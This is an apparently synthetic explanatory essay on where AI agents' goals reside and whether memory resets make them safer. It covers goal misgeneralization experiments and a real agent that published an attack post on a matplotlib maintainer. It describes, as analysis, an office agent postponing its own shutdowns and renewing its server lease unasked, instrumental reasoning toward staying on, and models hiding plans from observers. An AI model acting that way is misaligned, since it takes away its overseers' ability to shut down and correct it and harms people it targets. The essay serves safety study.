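# Where an AI agent's goals are stored, and whether resetting its memory makes it safer

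## What an agent stores, and what a reset erases

An AI agent is a program that works towards an outcome over many steps, such as looking something up, editing a file and checking the result, and chooses its actions as it goes. In most current agents, a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) chooses the actions, while ordinary software runs the tools and keeps the records. The agent's behaviour depends on both the model's parameters (or weights), which are the numbers inside the network set by training, and the agent's memory, which builds up afterwards as it works. Erasing the memory is an easy precaution to take against an agent that has picked up a bad aim. Whether it works depends on whether the aim is stored in the memory or the parameters, and writers on the subject disagree about that.

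An office agent might handle a small firm's invoices, calendar and mail, and keep a notes file that it reads when it starts work. Over some weeks, it comes to favour keeping itself running. It postpones planned shutdowns and renews the lease on its own server without being asked. The firm notices, and an administrator starts resetting the agent every night by closing the session and emptying the notes file. What remains of the agent after each reset?

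### The policy and its inputs

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, breaks an agent into four parts: a goal, a generator of courses of action, a memory, and an interface to the environment. A bare language model does not qualify, because it maps a prompt to a response and retains nothing afterwards. Foster means this as a conceptual breakdown, so the goal gets a letter of its own. In a running system it has to sit somewhere, as text or as numbers, and a notation that lists only the physical stores makes it easier to ask where:

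π(a | o, m; θ)

Here π is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action a. The observation o is what the agent currently receives, such as a new email or the output of a tool. The memory m is what the agent has retained from earlier and can consult now. The semicolon separates the parameters θ, which stay the same from one step to the next, from o and m, which change.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), writes the policy almost the same way but adds a symbol for the task the user has set. That symbol can go into m, since a language model receives its instructions as text, like the rest of its input. The survey also distinguishes the whole memory store from the part the agent retrieves for the current step. A line about shutdowns can stay in the office agent's notes for a month and have no effect until a retrieval step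 adds it to the model's input.

The nightly reset leaves θ unchanged and replaces m with a starting memory m₀, which holds only the standing instructions that the firm's software loads each morning. Any aim the agent has at nine o'clock must then come from θ, from m₀, or through o. An aim can come through o because the agent will look at a calendar and a file system that it altered the day before.

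Even a very good model needs m for some tasks. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that if two environments look alike at some point but call for incompatible actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must hold different memories at that point. For example, if two suppliers send the office agent identical reminders and the firm has already paid one of them, the agent has to remember which one. The theorem concerns information about the situation and doesn't settle whether the agent's goal is also stored in memory.

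### The four stores

Training sets an agent's *parameters*, and in most deployments they don't change while the agent works. Hu and colleagues count parameters as a form of memory. A discussion of resets is clearer if "memory" excludes the parameters, because a memory reset by definition leaves them unchanged.

The *context* is the text available to the model in the current session, from the instructions to the latest tool output. The network computes temporary internal values as it processes this text, and some designs also carry a hidden state forward from step to step. All of this disappears when the session ends.

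*Explicit memory* means notes or records outside the parameters that the agent reads back in later sessions. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a commercial coding assistant control of a body on a simulated island. They assigned it no task and left thirteen copies there for thirty hours each. Every hour they cleared the context and restored the island to its initial state, but kept each agent's memory files. Afterwards they gave the agents specific tasks and compared them with copies whose memory files were blank. When asked to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and the fresh ones 3.5. Both groups used the same model parameters, so the difference must have come from the files.

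The last category is the agent's *surroundings*, which include the calendar, the shared drive, scheduled jobs and sent mail. Anything the agent leaves there that a later session can read and act on is an external trace. The island agents lost their surroundings every hour but kept their notes, whereas the office agent loses its notes and keeps its surroundings.

| Operation | What it leaves intact | The office agent afterwards |
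|---|---|---|
| Clearing the context | Parameters, explicit memory, surroundings | Opens its notes and carries on |
| Deleting explicit memory | Parameters, surroundings, and the context of any session still open | Keeps what it has already read until the session ends |
| Rolling back the parameters to an earlier saved version | Context, explicit memory, surroundings | An older model reads the same notes |
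| Wiping the working environment | Parameters, context, and any notes kept elsewhere | Has a note about a postponed shutdown that the calendar no longer shows |

A memory reset combines the first two operations. In the morning, the office agent therefore still has its parameters and standing instructions, the server lease is still paid, and the shutdown is still set for the later date.

Information can move from an agent's stored text into its model's weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) describes a way to train a user's stored text into the weights so that the agent doesn't have to reread it on every turn. This weight memory did well on recent material, but it lost facts as they aged and could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. Lasting change of this kind during deployment is one form of continual learning. After it happens, deleting the text file no longer deletes the information,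 because a copy remains in the weights and only a rollback would remove it.

### What counts as a goal

An agent's goal can be defined as whatever in the system, when someone changes it, redirects the agent's behaviour towards a different outcome across many situations. This definition does not assume in advance where the goal is stored. It also does not imply that the agent is conscious, and the goal need not be written down as a sentence anywhere.

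Suppose the office agent does have staying on as a goal, and its notes list the 30th as the day the server lease runs out. If someone changes that date to the 15th, the agent renews two weeks sooner, so the date was a belief. If someone deletes its instructions for using the provider's website, the agent loses a skill, and it renews clumsily or asks a colleague to do it. If someone deletes the plan to "renew on Tuesday", it makes a new plan for Wednesday. The lease still gets renewed after each of these edits. But if someone changes the goal, the agent handles leases, backups and planned shutdowns differently all at once.

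*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains that goals, unlike habits, combine with new knowledge to steer behaviour. The standard animal experiment is reward devaluation, in which an outcome that used to be rewarding stops being so. For example, an experimenter moves the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops running to the old spot was acting on a goal, while a rat that keeps going there was acting on a habit.

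By this standard, some well-documented edits to memory changed the agents' skills and beliefs but not their goals. Cloos and colleagues edited one agent's files to erase every mention of making new blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. The agent's average tower-building score fell from six to two, while its scores on three other tasks stayed the same. They also removed another agent's false belief that blocks would not stack reliably when placed by hand, and its towers got taller. Both agents kept pursuing the task in their instructions.

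A change in behaviour is weak evidence that a goal has changed, even when the edit is to memory, so a test should measure the outcome the behaviour leads to. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, demonstrated this with robots that had to return a block to the tray it came from. They gave a fixed policy two different memories and kept its other inputs identical. The movements differed in every pair of memories, but the robot reliably headed for the tray each memory called for in only 20 of 64 pairs. In a second task, which involved swapping two blocks, the movements again differed in every pair, but the robot chose the same tray whichever memory it had.

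Researchers can also intervene inside the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. By changing one of the 32,768 values at one layer, they could often send it to a place they chose. Their control was partial, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so they inferred that the network also tracked the cheese in ways they had not found. Beliefs and goals are harder to tell apart inside a network than in a notes file, and one could read this edit as changing the network's belief about where the cheese is rather than its goal.

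Observing an agent's behaviour does not get around the difficulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions an observer would need to identify a goal from behaviour alone, including full observability, optimal pursuit of the goal and perfect generalisation to new environments. Even the initial guesses about a language model's goals are in dispute, whereas with animals, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, an observer can at least start from safe guesses such as feeding and fleeing.

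### The crossed test

The definition suggests an experiment in which two agents swap memories. Agent A is the office agent, with parameters θ_A and memory m_A. Agent B does the same job on a different model, with parameters θ_B and memory m_B, and lets shutdowns go ahead. Swapping the memories gives the pairs (θ_A, m_B) and (θ_B, m_A). The experimenter then gives both agents the same task in identical surroundings and schedules a shutdown. Each agent either lets the shutdown go ahead or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

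1. Each agent takes up the other's aim. The goal travelled with the memory, and a reset would have removed it.
2. Each keeps its own. The goal is in the parameters, and a reset leaves it in place.
3. Each ends up somewhere in between, or follows one aim in some situations and the other elsewhere. Both stores contribute, and a reset weakens the goal by an amount one would have to measure.
4. Neither aim shows up in either agent. The goal then needed that particular memory together with those particular parameters, or it depended on something in the old surroundings that the experimenter left behind.

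*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this one. The researchers ran a closed social network of fifty agents, each with a fixed persona prompt (a text describing who it is meant to be) and a memory that it wrote itself. They then transplanted either the persona or the memory of an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona into other agents, and also transplanted theirs into it. Across twenty pairs, either transplant moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards its donor on a battery of personality measures, and memory had a slightly larger effect than persona. When the researchers restarted a world with two agents' memories and conversations swapped, each agent behaved like the one whose history it had received, starting with its next turn.

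That resembles the third result, but it bears on only half of the question. All fifty agents ran on the same model, so θ never varied, and the persona and the memory are both text, so both belong to m. The agents had no assigned goals, and all the transplants involved a single authoritarian agent. The narrower lesson for the office agent is that emptying the notes while reloading the same standing instructions removes only part of what the text contributes.

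Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, did cross both halves, the model and its memory, though they tested recall of facts. Two small models each wrote notes on the same 48 invented histories, then answered questions from their own notes and from the other's. Using the other model's notes changed one model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and the other's by about 13 in the opposite direction. When the models stored the same facts in a fixed table-like format, the swap made almost no difference.

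The coding experiments in *REM* (2026) suggest the same thing. The same memory raised the success rate of three weaker models by one to four points and lowered it for two stronger ones by two to nine, though each model was run only once. These are effects on knowledge and skill rather than goals, but they still complicate the crossed test, because an agent that doesn't adopt a donor's goal may have just misread the donor's notes.

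### Tendencies that need no entry of their own

The office agent's preference for staying on may not be stored as a separate item at all. An instrumental tendency is a disposition to seek something that is useful for many different goals, such as continued operation, money or access to other systems. Suppose the agent's only task is to see that every invoice is paid by the end of the month. If this is more likely to happen with the agent running than with the agent switched off and somebody else doing the work, staying on serves the task. The same comparison applies if the task is booking meetings or answering mail. An agent that plans competently can work this out each time from its task and the shutdown notice on the calendar, without a line about shutdown in its notes or a separate aim about it in its parameters.

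The behaviour that alarmed the firm could therefore have come from a written note, a disposition that training left in the parameters, or ordinary planning to get invoices paid. Emptying the notes file removes the note but leaves the disposition unchanged. The planning returns as soon as the firm gives the agent its work for the day and the agent sees that a shutdown is due.

A version of the devaluation test could help tell them apart. The firm arranges for a second agent to finish the invoices just as well, so that q equals p, and makes sure the office agent knows this. If the office agent now leaves the shutdown date alone, its preference for staying on came from the task. If it keeps postponing the date, something else in the system favours staying on, and the crossed test can help locate it.

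There are three views about where an agent's goals are stored. According to the memory view, they are in the text the agent reads and writes, so erasing that text removes them. According to the policy view, training puts them in the parameters, which a memory reset doesn't change. According to the joint view, a goal arises from the combination of a particular memory and a particular policy, so a reset may remove it temporarily and similar experience may bring it back.

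## The view that goals are written in memory

The fullest case for the memory view is *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. It describes a language agent as a language model joined to one or more files of ordinary sentences. Some sentences act as the agent's beliefs, and others as its desires, plans and observations. The program around the model gives each sentence its role by controlling when the model receives it and what the model then has to do. For instance, the program might send the model the beliefs and desires together and prompt it for a plan that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs are true.

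People explain each other's behaviour in the same terms, so anyone who reads the files should be able to predict the agent much as they would predict a colleague. The argument applies even if the agent has no real beliefs or desires, as long as it acts as though it does. If the argument is right, the office agent's preference for staying on is a sentence in a file, or follows from one, and the administrator can find that sentence and delete it.

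### How a generative agent works

The main example in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) is Smallville, a simulated small town of twenty-five characters who all ran on the same language model, gpt-3.5-turbo. Any lasting difference between two characters, such as the pharmacist and the music student, therefore had to come from the text given to the model.

The researchers wrote a paragraph about each character's job and relationships, and the program stored each phrase as a separate memory. From then on, everything the character saw or did went into the same time-stamped list, the memory stream. The stream soon grew too long for the model to read whole, so the program scored every entry against the current situation and passed on the highest scorers that would fit:

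score = recency + importance + relevance

The program rescales each term to run from 0 to 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. The model rates the importance of each event from 1 to 10 (it gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush on a date). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to what the character is dealing with.

Two or three times a day, when enough important events had accumulated, the program prompted the model to draw general conclusions from the latest hundred records. From entries about reading and library visits, the model produced the statement that a student named Klaus was dedicated to his research. The program stored that statement in the stream too, with pointers to the records it was based on. The model also generated a plan for each day, broke it into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes,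 and revised it when something unexpected happened. Without a stored plan, the model would have had Klaus eat lunch at noon and again at 12:30 and 1:00.

A single sentence in this system could set off a lot of behaviour. The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days she invited guests and decorated a café, and five of the twelve characters she invited came. When a user, speaking as the "inner voice" of John, the pharmacist, told him that he was going to stand in the local election, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

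Park and colleagues then interviewed the characters with parts of the memory stream switched off, and a hundred people ranked the answers by believability. Characters with the whole stream ranked first. Those with none of it ranked last, about level with answers written by crowdworkers, and one no longer knew who her acquaintance was. A good deal of what made up a character was therefore in the text. But the judges ranked only believability, and a character who has forgotten her friends may still have the same goals.

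### Why written goals might be easier to get right

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design eases three problems of training a goal into a network. One is reward misspecification, where the training reward fails to capture what the designer wants. For example, researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. With a language agent, the designer can write that the red brick should go on top of the blue one, and the model does not treat flipping the brick as stacking it.

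Another problem is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys it didn't need. A language agent that knows what keys are for should collect only as many as there are chests. Even if colour and shape always go together in its surroundings, the designer can tell it which one matters.

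Another problem is uninterpretability, the difficulty of working out why a network did what it did. People can read a language agent's desires and plans. The paper concedes that the network producing those plans is opaque, but points out that human plans also depend on neurons that nobody can read.

All of these advantages depend on the model's common sense, which comes from its parameters. The paper itself mentions that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, explained how to steal without getting caught. Its trainers had wanted helpful answers to harmless questions, but it seemed to have learned to be helpful even when the question was harmful. A designer who writes goals down doesn't have to invent a reward for stacking bricks, but someone still has to train a model that interprets the written goal as intended.

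The paper quantifies the benefit, starting from a 2021 report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a series of steps. AGI here means an agent that can pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Each probability in the table is conditional on AGI arriving and on the steps above it having already happened.

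| Step | Carlsmith | Larger reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems unlikely to seek power are much harder to build than equally able ones that may | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All of them | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

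The larger reductions divide two of the probabilities by ten and another by two, which lowers the total risk about two-hundredfold. The smaller reductions cut the first two by half and the other by a quarter, which lowers it about fivefold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarize the effect as a roughly tenfold reduction, which lies between these figures but doesn't follow from either. Their estimate also includes a guess about how widely people will use language agents.

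The reductions aren't independent, because they all rely on the goals being in readable text, which makes alignment easier, dangerous inputs rarer and power-seeking easier to catch. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the goals are in readable text and accepts the larger reductions in that case, but keeps Carlsmith's figures for the remaining 10%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the goals are somewhere else.

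### Characters called up by context

A more general version of the memory view doesn't depend on files. *Simulators*, an essay from the GPT-3 era by the pseudonymous writer janus, starts from how models like GPT-3 learn. They are trained to predict the next piece of text, and the texts come from people with every sort of aim, so a good predictor has to be able to continue all of them.

The essay compares the model to the laws of physics and its characters to the things those laws govern. The same laws apply to people with opposite aims and to objects with none, such as rocks. In reinforcement learning, where an agent is trained by trial and error for reward, the policy and the agent are usually considered the same thing. In the essay, the policy is the network and the agent is whichever character the text leads it to simulate. That character can disappear when the scene changes. janus concludes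 that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and that the network itself does not have the goal of making any particular character succeed.

Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that the context may never settle on a single character. They compare this to a game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a model answering the questions never picks one, and each answer only rules out the objects that don't fit. A conversation likewise narrows down the roles a model might be playing, usually without reducing them to one. On this account, notes about postponed shutdowns would make the office agent more likely to continue as a character who postpones shutdowns.

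janus's argument has an important condition attached. The model has no direct incentive to control its own prompts because, during training, it never writes text that it then has to read. That was true of pure prediction. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which the output of one step becomes part of the input to the next. *Janus Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the worry that follows: a pure predictor may be harmless, but further training on human feedback could produce a simulator that reliably simulates one agent, and that agent could have the wrong goals. Such a character would come with the parameters, and would be there before anyone had written a prompt.

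### What a reset would do

If goals are in the text, a reset replaces the agent's goal with whatever goal the starting memory m₀ contains. The administrator may not need a full reset, since one sentence made John a candidate and, on this view, another could have reversed that.

In an agent built like those in Smallville, a line about keeping the server running would soon have led to plans and general conclusions, each stored as a separate entry. Deleting the original line would leave those entries in place. The pointers from conclusions to evidence would help someone trace them, but wiping the whole memory is simpler. The wipe also has to cover the standing instructions if they contain the goal.

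The role-play version supports a weaker conclusion about resets. A nightly reset keeps an agent that resists shutdown from lasting more than a day, but another can appear in any new session. This is because clearing the context brings back the full range of characters, and the parameters determine how often each one appears. Suppose, for illustration, that each fresh session has a 1% chance of producing an agent that resists shutdown, and that sessions are independent. Over a hundred nights, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

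### Whether the sentences mean what they say

Deleting a sentence from memory deletes the goal only if the sentence means what it seems to mean. One critic of the paper imagined a program that turns every task into its opposite before saving it and turns it back when reading it. An agent asked to write a poem would save an instruction not to write one, and would then write it. The two philosophers replied that the words needn't have their ordinary meaning, because someone who knows a particular agent's architecture can work out how to translate them.

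That answer works well for the imagined program, whose code anyone can inspect. In a real language agent, the model does most of the interpreting, and how it interprets text is stored in its parameters. When Goyal and Ray swapped notes between two models, the same words affected each model differently. To learn how a model translates a sentence into behaviour, one has to edit the sentence and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly, because knowing the program isn't enough.

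Stored reasoning may also leave out what produced the decision. In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 justified answers that the prompt had hinted at and never mentioned the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't make the mistake when they tried it. The claim about prompts doesn't fit a working agent very well, since its prompt includes incoming mail and its own earlier notes, either of which can strongly favour one answer. The GPT-4 result comes from a small check on one model that is now old.

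A reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked how much of what a person believes and wants could be put into text. A human planner has a brain as well as written notes. The paper treats the language model as doing the reasoning and the files as holding the agent's desires, but it has no test showing that the files hold all of them.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an agent with a personality file used the account crabby-rathbun to offer a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the pull request, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026).

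The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model tools and a set of text files to work from. Its operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh (2026) reproduces the operator's statement and the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, but could not verify either. *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, published by The Decoder, quotes a line from OpenClaw's standard template: "You are not a chatbot. You are becoming someone." In Rathbun's file, this had become "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The file also included instructions not to stand down when right, to call things out and to champion free speech.

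These lines largely explain the tone of the post. A character who is a programming god and never backs down could easily treat a rejected contribution as an insult. The file showed no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to bypass models' safety training, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was.

The file explains much less about why the agent researched a particular person and published about 1,100 words against him. Nothing in it calls for that, and its "only real rule" begins by telling the agent not to be an asshole. Part of the explanation is that the operator had told the agent to blog frequently and often answered its questions with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The rest must come from how the model interpreted all this text, and a different model might have written a polite complaint.

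The agent may not have acted alone, either. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He also leaves open who wrote the combative lines. The file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" was added.

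The operator claimed to have switched between models from several companies. This could have served as a rough version of the crossed test, since the parameters would have changed while the file stayed fixed. But the account doesn't identify the model that wrote the post, and there is no comparison run with the same model, the same rejection and the standard template. A firm with an agent like this would at least learn that it needs to restore SOUL.md as well as clear the agent's work notes. The standard version of SOUL.md also includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it.

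### Aims in the underlying model

The most serious objection to the memory view is that the model might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model, GPT-10, that receives the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party and writes a plan that secretly serves a different goal. They think this is unlikely because the model wouldn't know that its answers were controlling an agent. Its parameters also don't change during use, so it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

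A critic responded that training on long tasks in effect teaches a model that it is running an agent. The two philosophers replied by asking readers to picture a model that answers prompts from hundreds of thousands of users and forgets each one straight away. They argued that to use an agent for its own ends, the model would have to recognise which prompts came from an agent that could act, form a plan for manipulating that agent, and store the plan where the model could find it again but outside observers couldn't detect it.

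Agents no longer have much trouble recognising their situation. Rathbun's file describes it directly: "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files *are* your memory." Agents of 2026 also write and revise plans as part of their ordinary work, so they have some of the planning ability required. It is disputed whether the models behind them have goals that conflict with their instructions, and the matplotlib case can't settle this because the attack fits the character described in the file.

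Many agents can store information between sessions by writing to files that the software loads at the start of the next one. The island agents of Cloos and colleagues improved at their tasks this way. A plan is harder to hide in such a file when it is written in plain English, but it might still go unnoticed if nobody reads the file. Rathbun's operator couldn't say when certain lines had entered a file about a page long.

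The philosophers also answered that by "language agent" they don't mean a model trained to act as an agent and then left to operate in the world. They claim only that some ways of building agents are safer. This defence is reasonable, but it means the paper's safety claims don't automatically extend to an agent whose model has had that training and knows what its files are for.

The list of conditions also covers only plans that have to survive from one call to the next. It leaves out dispositions in the parameters, which don't need to be carried over because the same parameters are there at every call. The paper suggests having ten copies of the model agree on a plan before the agent acts, which would catch occasional errors but not a disposition that all ten share.

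Smallville itself is a mild example. Park and colleagues noticed that their characters were too cooperative, and suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Other characters kept suggesting things for Isabella's party that didn't match her written interests, such as a Shakespeare reading. She rarely refused, and in time she described herself as very interested in literature. Nobody had written that she should be so agreeable. If the researchers' suspicion is right, her agreeableness came from the parameters and then changed the text, so restoring her original paragraph would remove her new interest in literature but leave her just as easy to persuade.

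Even a personality file can end up in a model's parameters. Willison (2025) describes the "soul doc", Anthropic staff's name for a long document about the character of the company's model, Claude. Anthropic had used the document in training, and people extracted mostly faithful versions of it from the model. An administrator can edit SOUL.md, but clearing Claude's context would not remove the effects of the soul doc.

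## The view that goals are trained into the policy

On the policy view, an agent can have a goal that nobody wrote down. In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make behaviour that earned more reward more likely. If two dispositions earn the same reward during training, the reward does not favour the one the trainer had in mind.

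*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which an agent earns reward when a lamp is on, and the only way to light it is to press a button and wait ten seconds. An agent that aims at light and an agent that aims at button presses will both press as often as they can, so nobody can tell them apart by watching. The timing of the reward is a clue, since it comes with the light and not with the press, but training evaluates an agent by its behavior, which is the same for both agents.

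If training happens to produce the button-presser, its goal stays in the parameters after training stops. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a trained agent keeps acting to get the rewards it has learned to expect, even if it never receives any once it is in use.

### Keys, cheese and coins

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the idea its first experimental support. The researchers trained agents on simple video games, then changed one thing about each game and watched what the agents went after. Software generated 100,000 different training levels, so an agent couldn't do well by memorising a route.

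In one game, the agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and opening chests. Each chest uses up a key, and only chests earn reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well if it collected every key and opened chests as it came across them. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which was shown in the corner of the screen. The paper doesn't report how often either behavior occurred, but the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training.

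The second game was the cheese maze, with a mouse as the agent. When the researchers moved the cheese out of the upper right corner, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. In another version, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line, so the agent could have learned to seek either the colour or the shape. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it usually followed colour, choosing the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

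The third game, CoinRun, has a coin at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When the coin was moved, the agent still ran to the end and often skipped the coin. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just heading right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the wall. One training run had therefore produced different wrong targets in two parts of the same system.

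These are all cases of goal misgeneralization, because the agents kept their skills in the new levels but used them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct in these games, since the agents received it only for the coin or the chest. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts goal misgeneralization with capability misgeneralization, where the agent becomes incompetent. Better planning usually helps an incompetent agent, but it can make a misdirected one worse because the agent pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

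These agents also had no memory. The network received only the current picture, with no earlier frames or hidden state, and returned an action. In the notation π(a | o, m; θ), m was empty. The mouse still went to the corner, and erasing its memory before every step would not have changed that. This is about the clearest evidence there is for the policy view, though the agents were small and each had been trained on only one game.

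### How a stand-in wins

The agent was rewarded for chests but learned to pursue keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to instill a proxy when it is easier to learn than the real objective. The proxy may depend on simpler visual features, or it may come up more often. The keys agent got much more practice at collecting keys than it would have if it had valued only chests.

Hubinger and colleagues add that a proxy saves the agent work. An agent trained to value keys doesn't have to work out in each maze that they are worth having, and can concentrate on getting to them. They compare this to evolution. People avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Avoiding pain takes much less reasoning, and it works well as long as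 the things that hurt also reduce fitness.

An agent could learn to seek staying on in the same way. Suppose the office agent's model was trained on long tasks, and runs that stopped early received no reward because the work was unfinished. Continuing to run would then have accompanied success as reliably as keys did. Training might have led the agent to seek it for its own sake, even if the training material never mentioned shutdown. This is a conjecture, which the game experiments make plausible, but they don't show that it has happened in any particular model.

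Training can also remove a policy's reliance on a proxy, or prevent it. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. The proxy was more persistent in the maze. As the researchers widened the area where the cheese could appear, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the area was quite large. A policy can evidently keep using a proxy even when it no longer matches the goal perfectly in training.

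### Goals and pointers to goals

In the cases so far, the goal is stored entirely in the parameters. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a mixed arrangement, in which a trained network searches for actions that score well on its own objective, which need not match the reward. Information about the reward can enter such a network in two ways. Training can build it into the network's objective, or the network can get it from its input, as information about what the trainers want. In the second case, the objective may come to "point to" that information, so that the agent pursues whatever the information describes. Or the objective may stay the same, and the agent only has information about what the trainers want.

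This work is about training and doesn't discuss wiping the memory of an agent in use, but the effect of a reset follows from where each part is stored.

| Relation to the trainers' objective | In the parameters | In the input or memory | After a memory reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | The objective itself | Nothing essential | The agent pursues the same objective |
| Pointed to | A disposition to pursue what the description says | The description | The agent pursues whatever description it finds next |
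| Known but not shared | A different objective | Some or all of what the agent knows about its trainers | The agent keeps its own objective and may have to work out again what its trainers want |

A language model that follows instructions closely resembles the middle row. The office agent's invoice task is in the text, while its tendency to follow instructions in the text is in the weights. An administrator who deletes the invoice instructions removes that task, but the agent remains ready to take up another. Whether the deletion makes the agent safer therefore depends on what it reads next.

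According to Hubinger and colleagues, a pointer takes up less room than a built-in objective, because the surroundings supply details that a built-in objective has to contain from the start. But they add that an agent with a pointer has to spend time finding out what to pursue, so training that penalises slow answers would tend to favour a built-in objective.

A pointer also needs something to interpret it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied agents that receive their goal as an input and move around an environment of four rooms. The researchers altered the network's internal representation of a patch in the top-right room so that it matched the representation of the goal. The goal in the input stayed the same, but the agent frequently detoured into the patch, even on runs where it later reached the real goal. Where the agent went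 depended on which places were similar to the goal in its learned representations, and erasing and re-entering the goal would not have corrected that.

The bottom row is the worrying case, and memory can contribute to it. An agent that carries information from one episode to the next can build on its earlier thinking, and Hubinger and colleagues note that this may happen faster than training corrects its objective. Erasing the memory interrupts that process. However, Hubinger and colleagues consider it equally possible for the agent to learn about its trainers through parameter updates, and erasing the memory doesn't remove that knowledge.

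### Looking for goals inside small agents

If goals are in the parameters, researchers should be able to find them there, or at least change them. Mini and colleagues tried this on one of the maze networks that Langosco's team had trained, which they also redirected by editing a single internal value. They first studied its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Predictions based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point of decision, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network seemed to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze seemed to affect which one it followed.

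The researchers then found that, at one layer, 11 of the network's 128 channels (grids of values that roughly map onto the maze) tracked where the cheese was. They replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the point of decision changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carried the cheese's location, along with a little other information.

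They also computed a vector, the difference between the network's internal values with the cheese present and with it absent. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if the cheese were not there, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect, so neither vector could both strengthen and weaken a goal.

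All of these edits changed temporary values, which the network recomputes from the picture at every step. Once the editing stops, the same parameters produce the original values again, and the mouse returns to its original behavior.

*Searching for Goals*, a write-up of preliminary research, went on to edit the parameters themselves. The agent was a network of about five million parameters, trained for a billion steps to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft where players gather materials, craft tools and fight monsters. Unlike the mouse, it had a kind of memory, a buffer of past observations.

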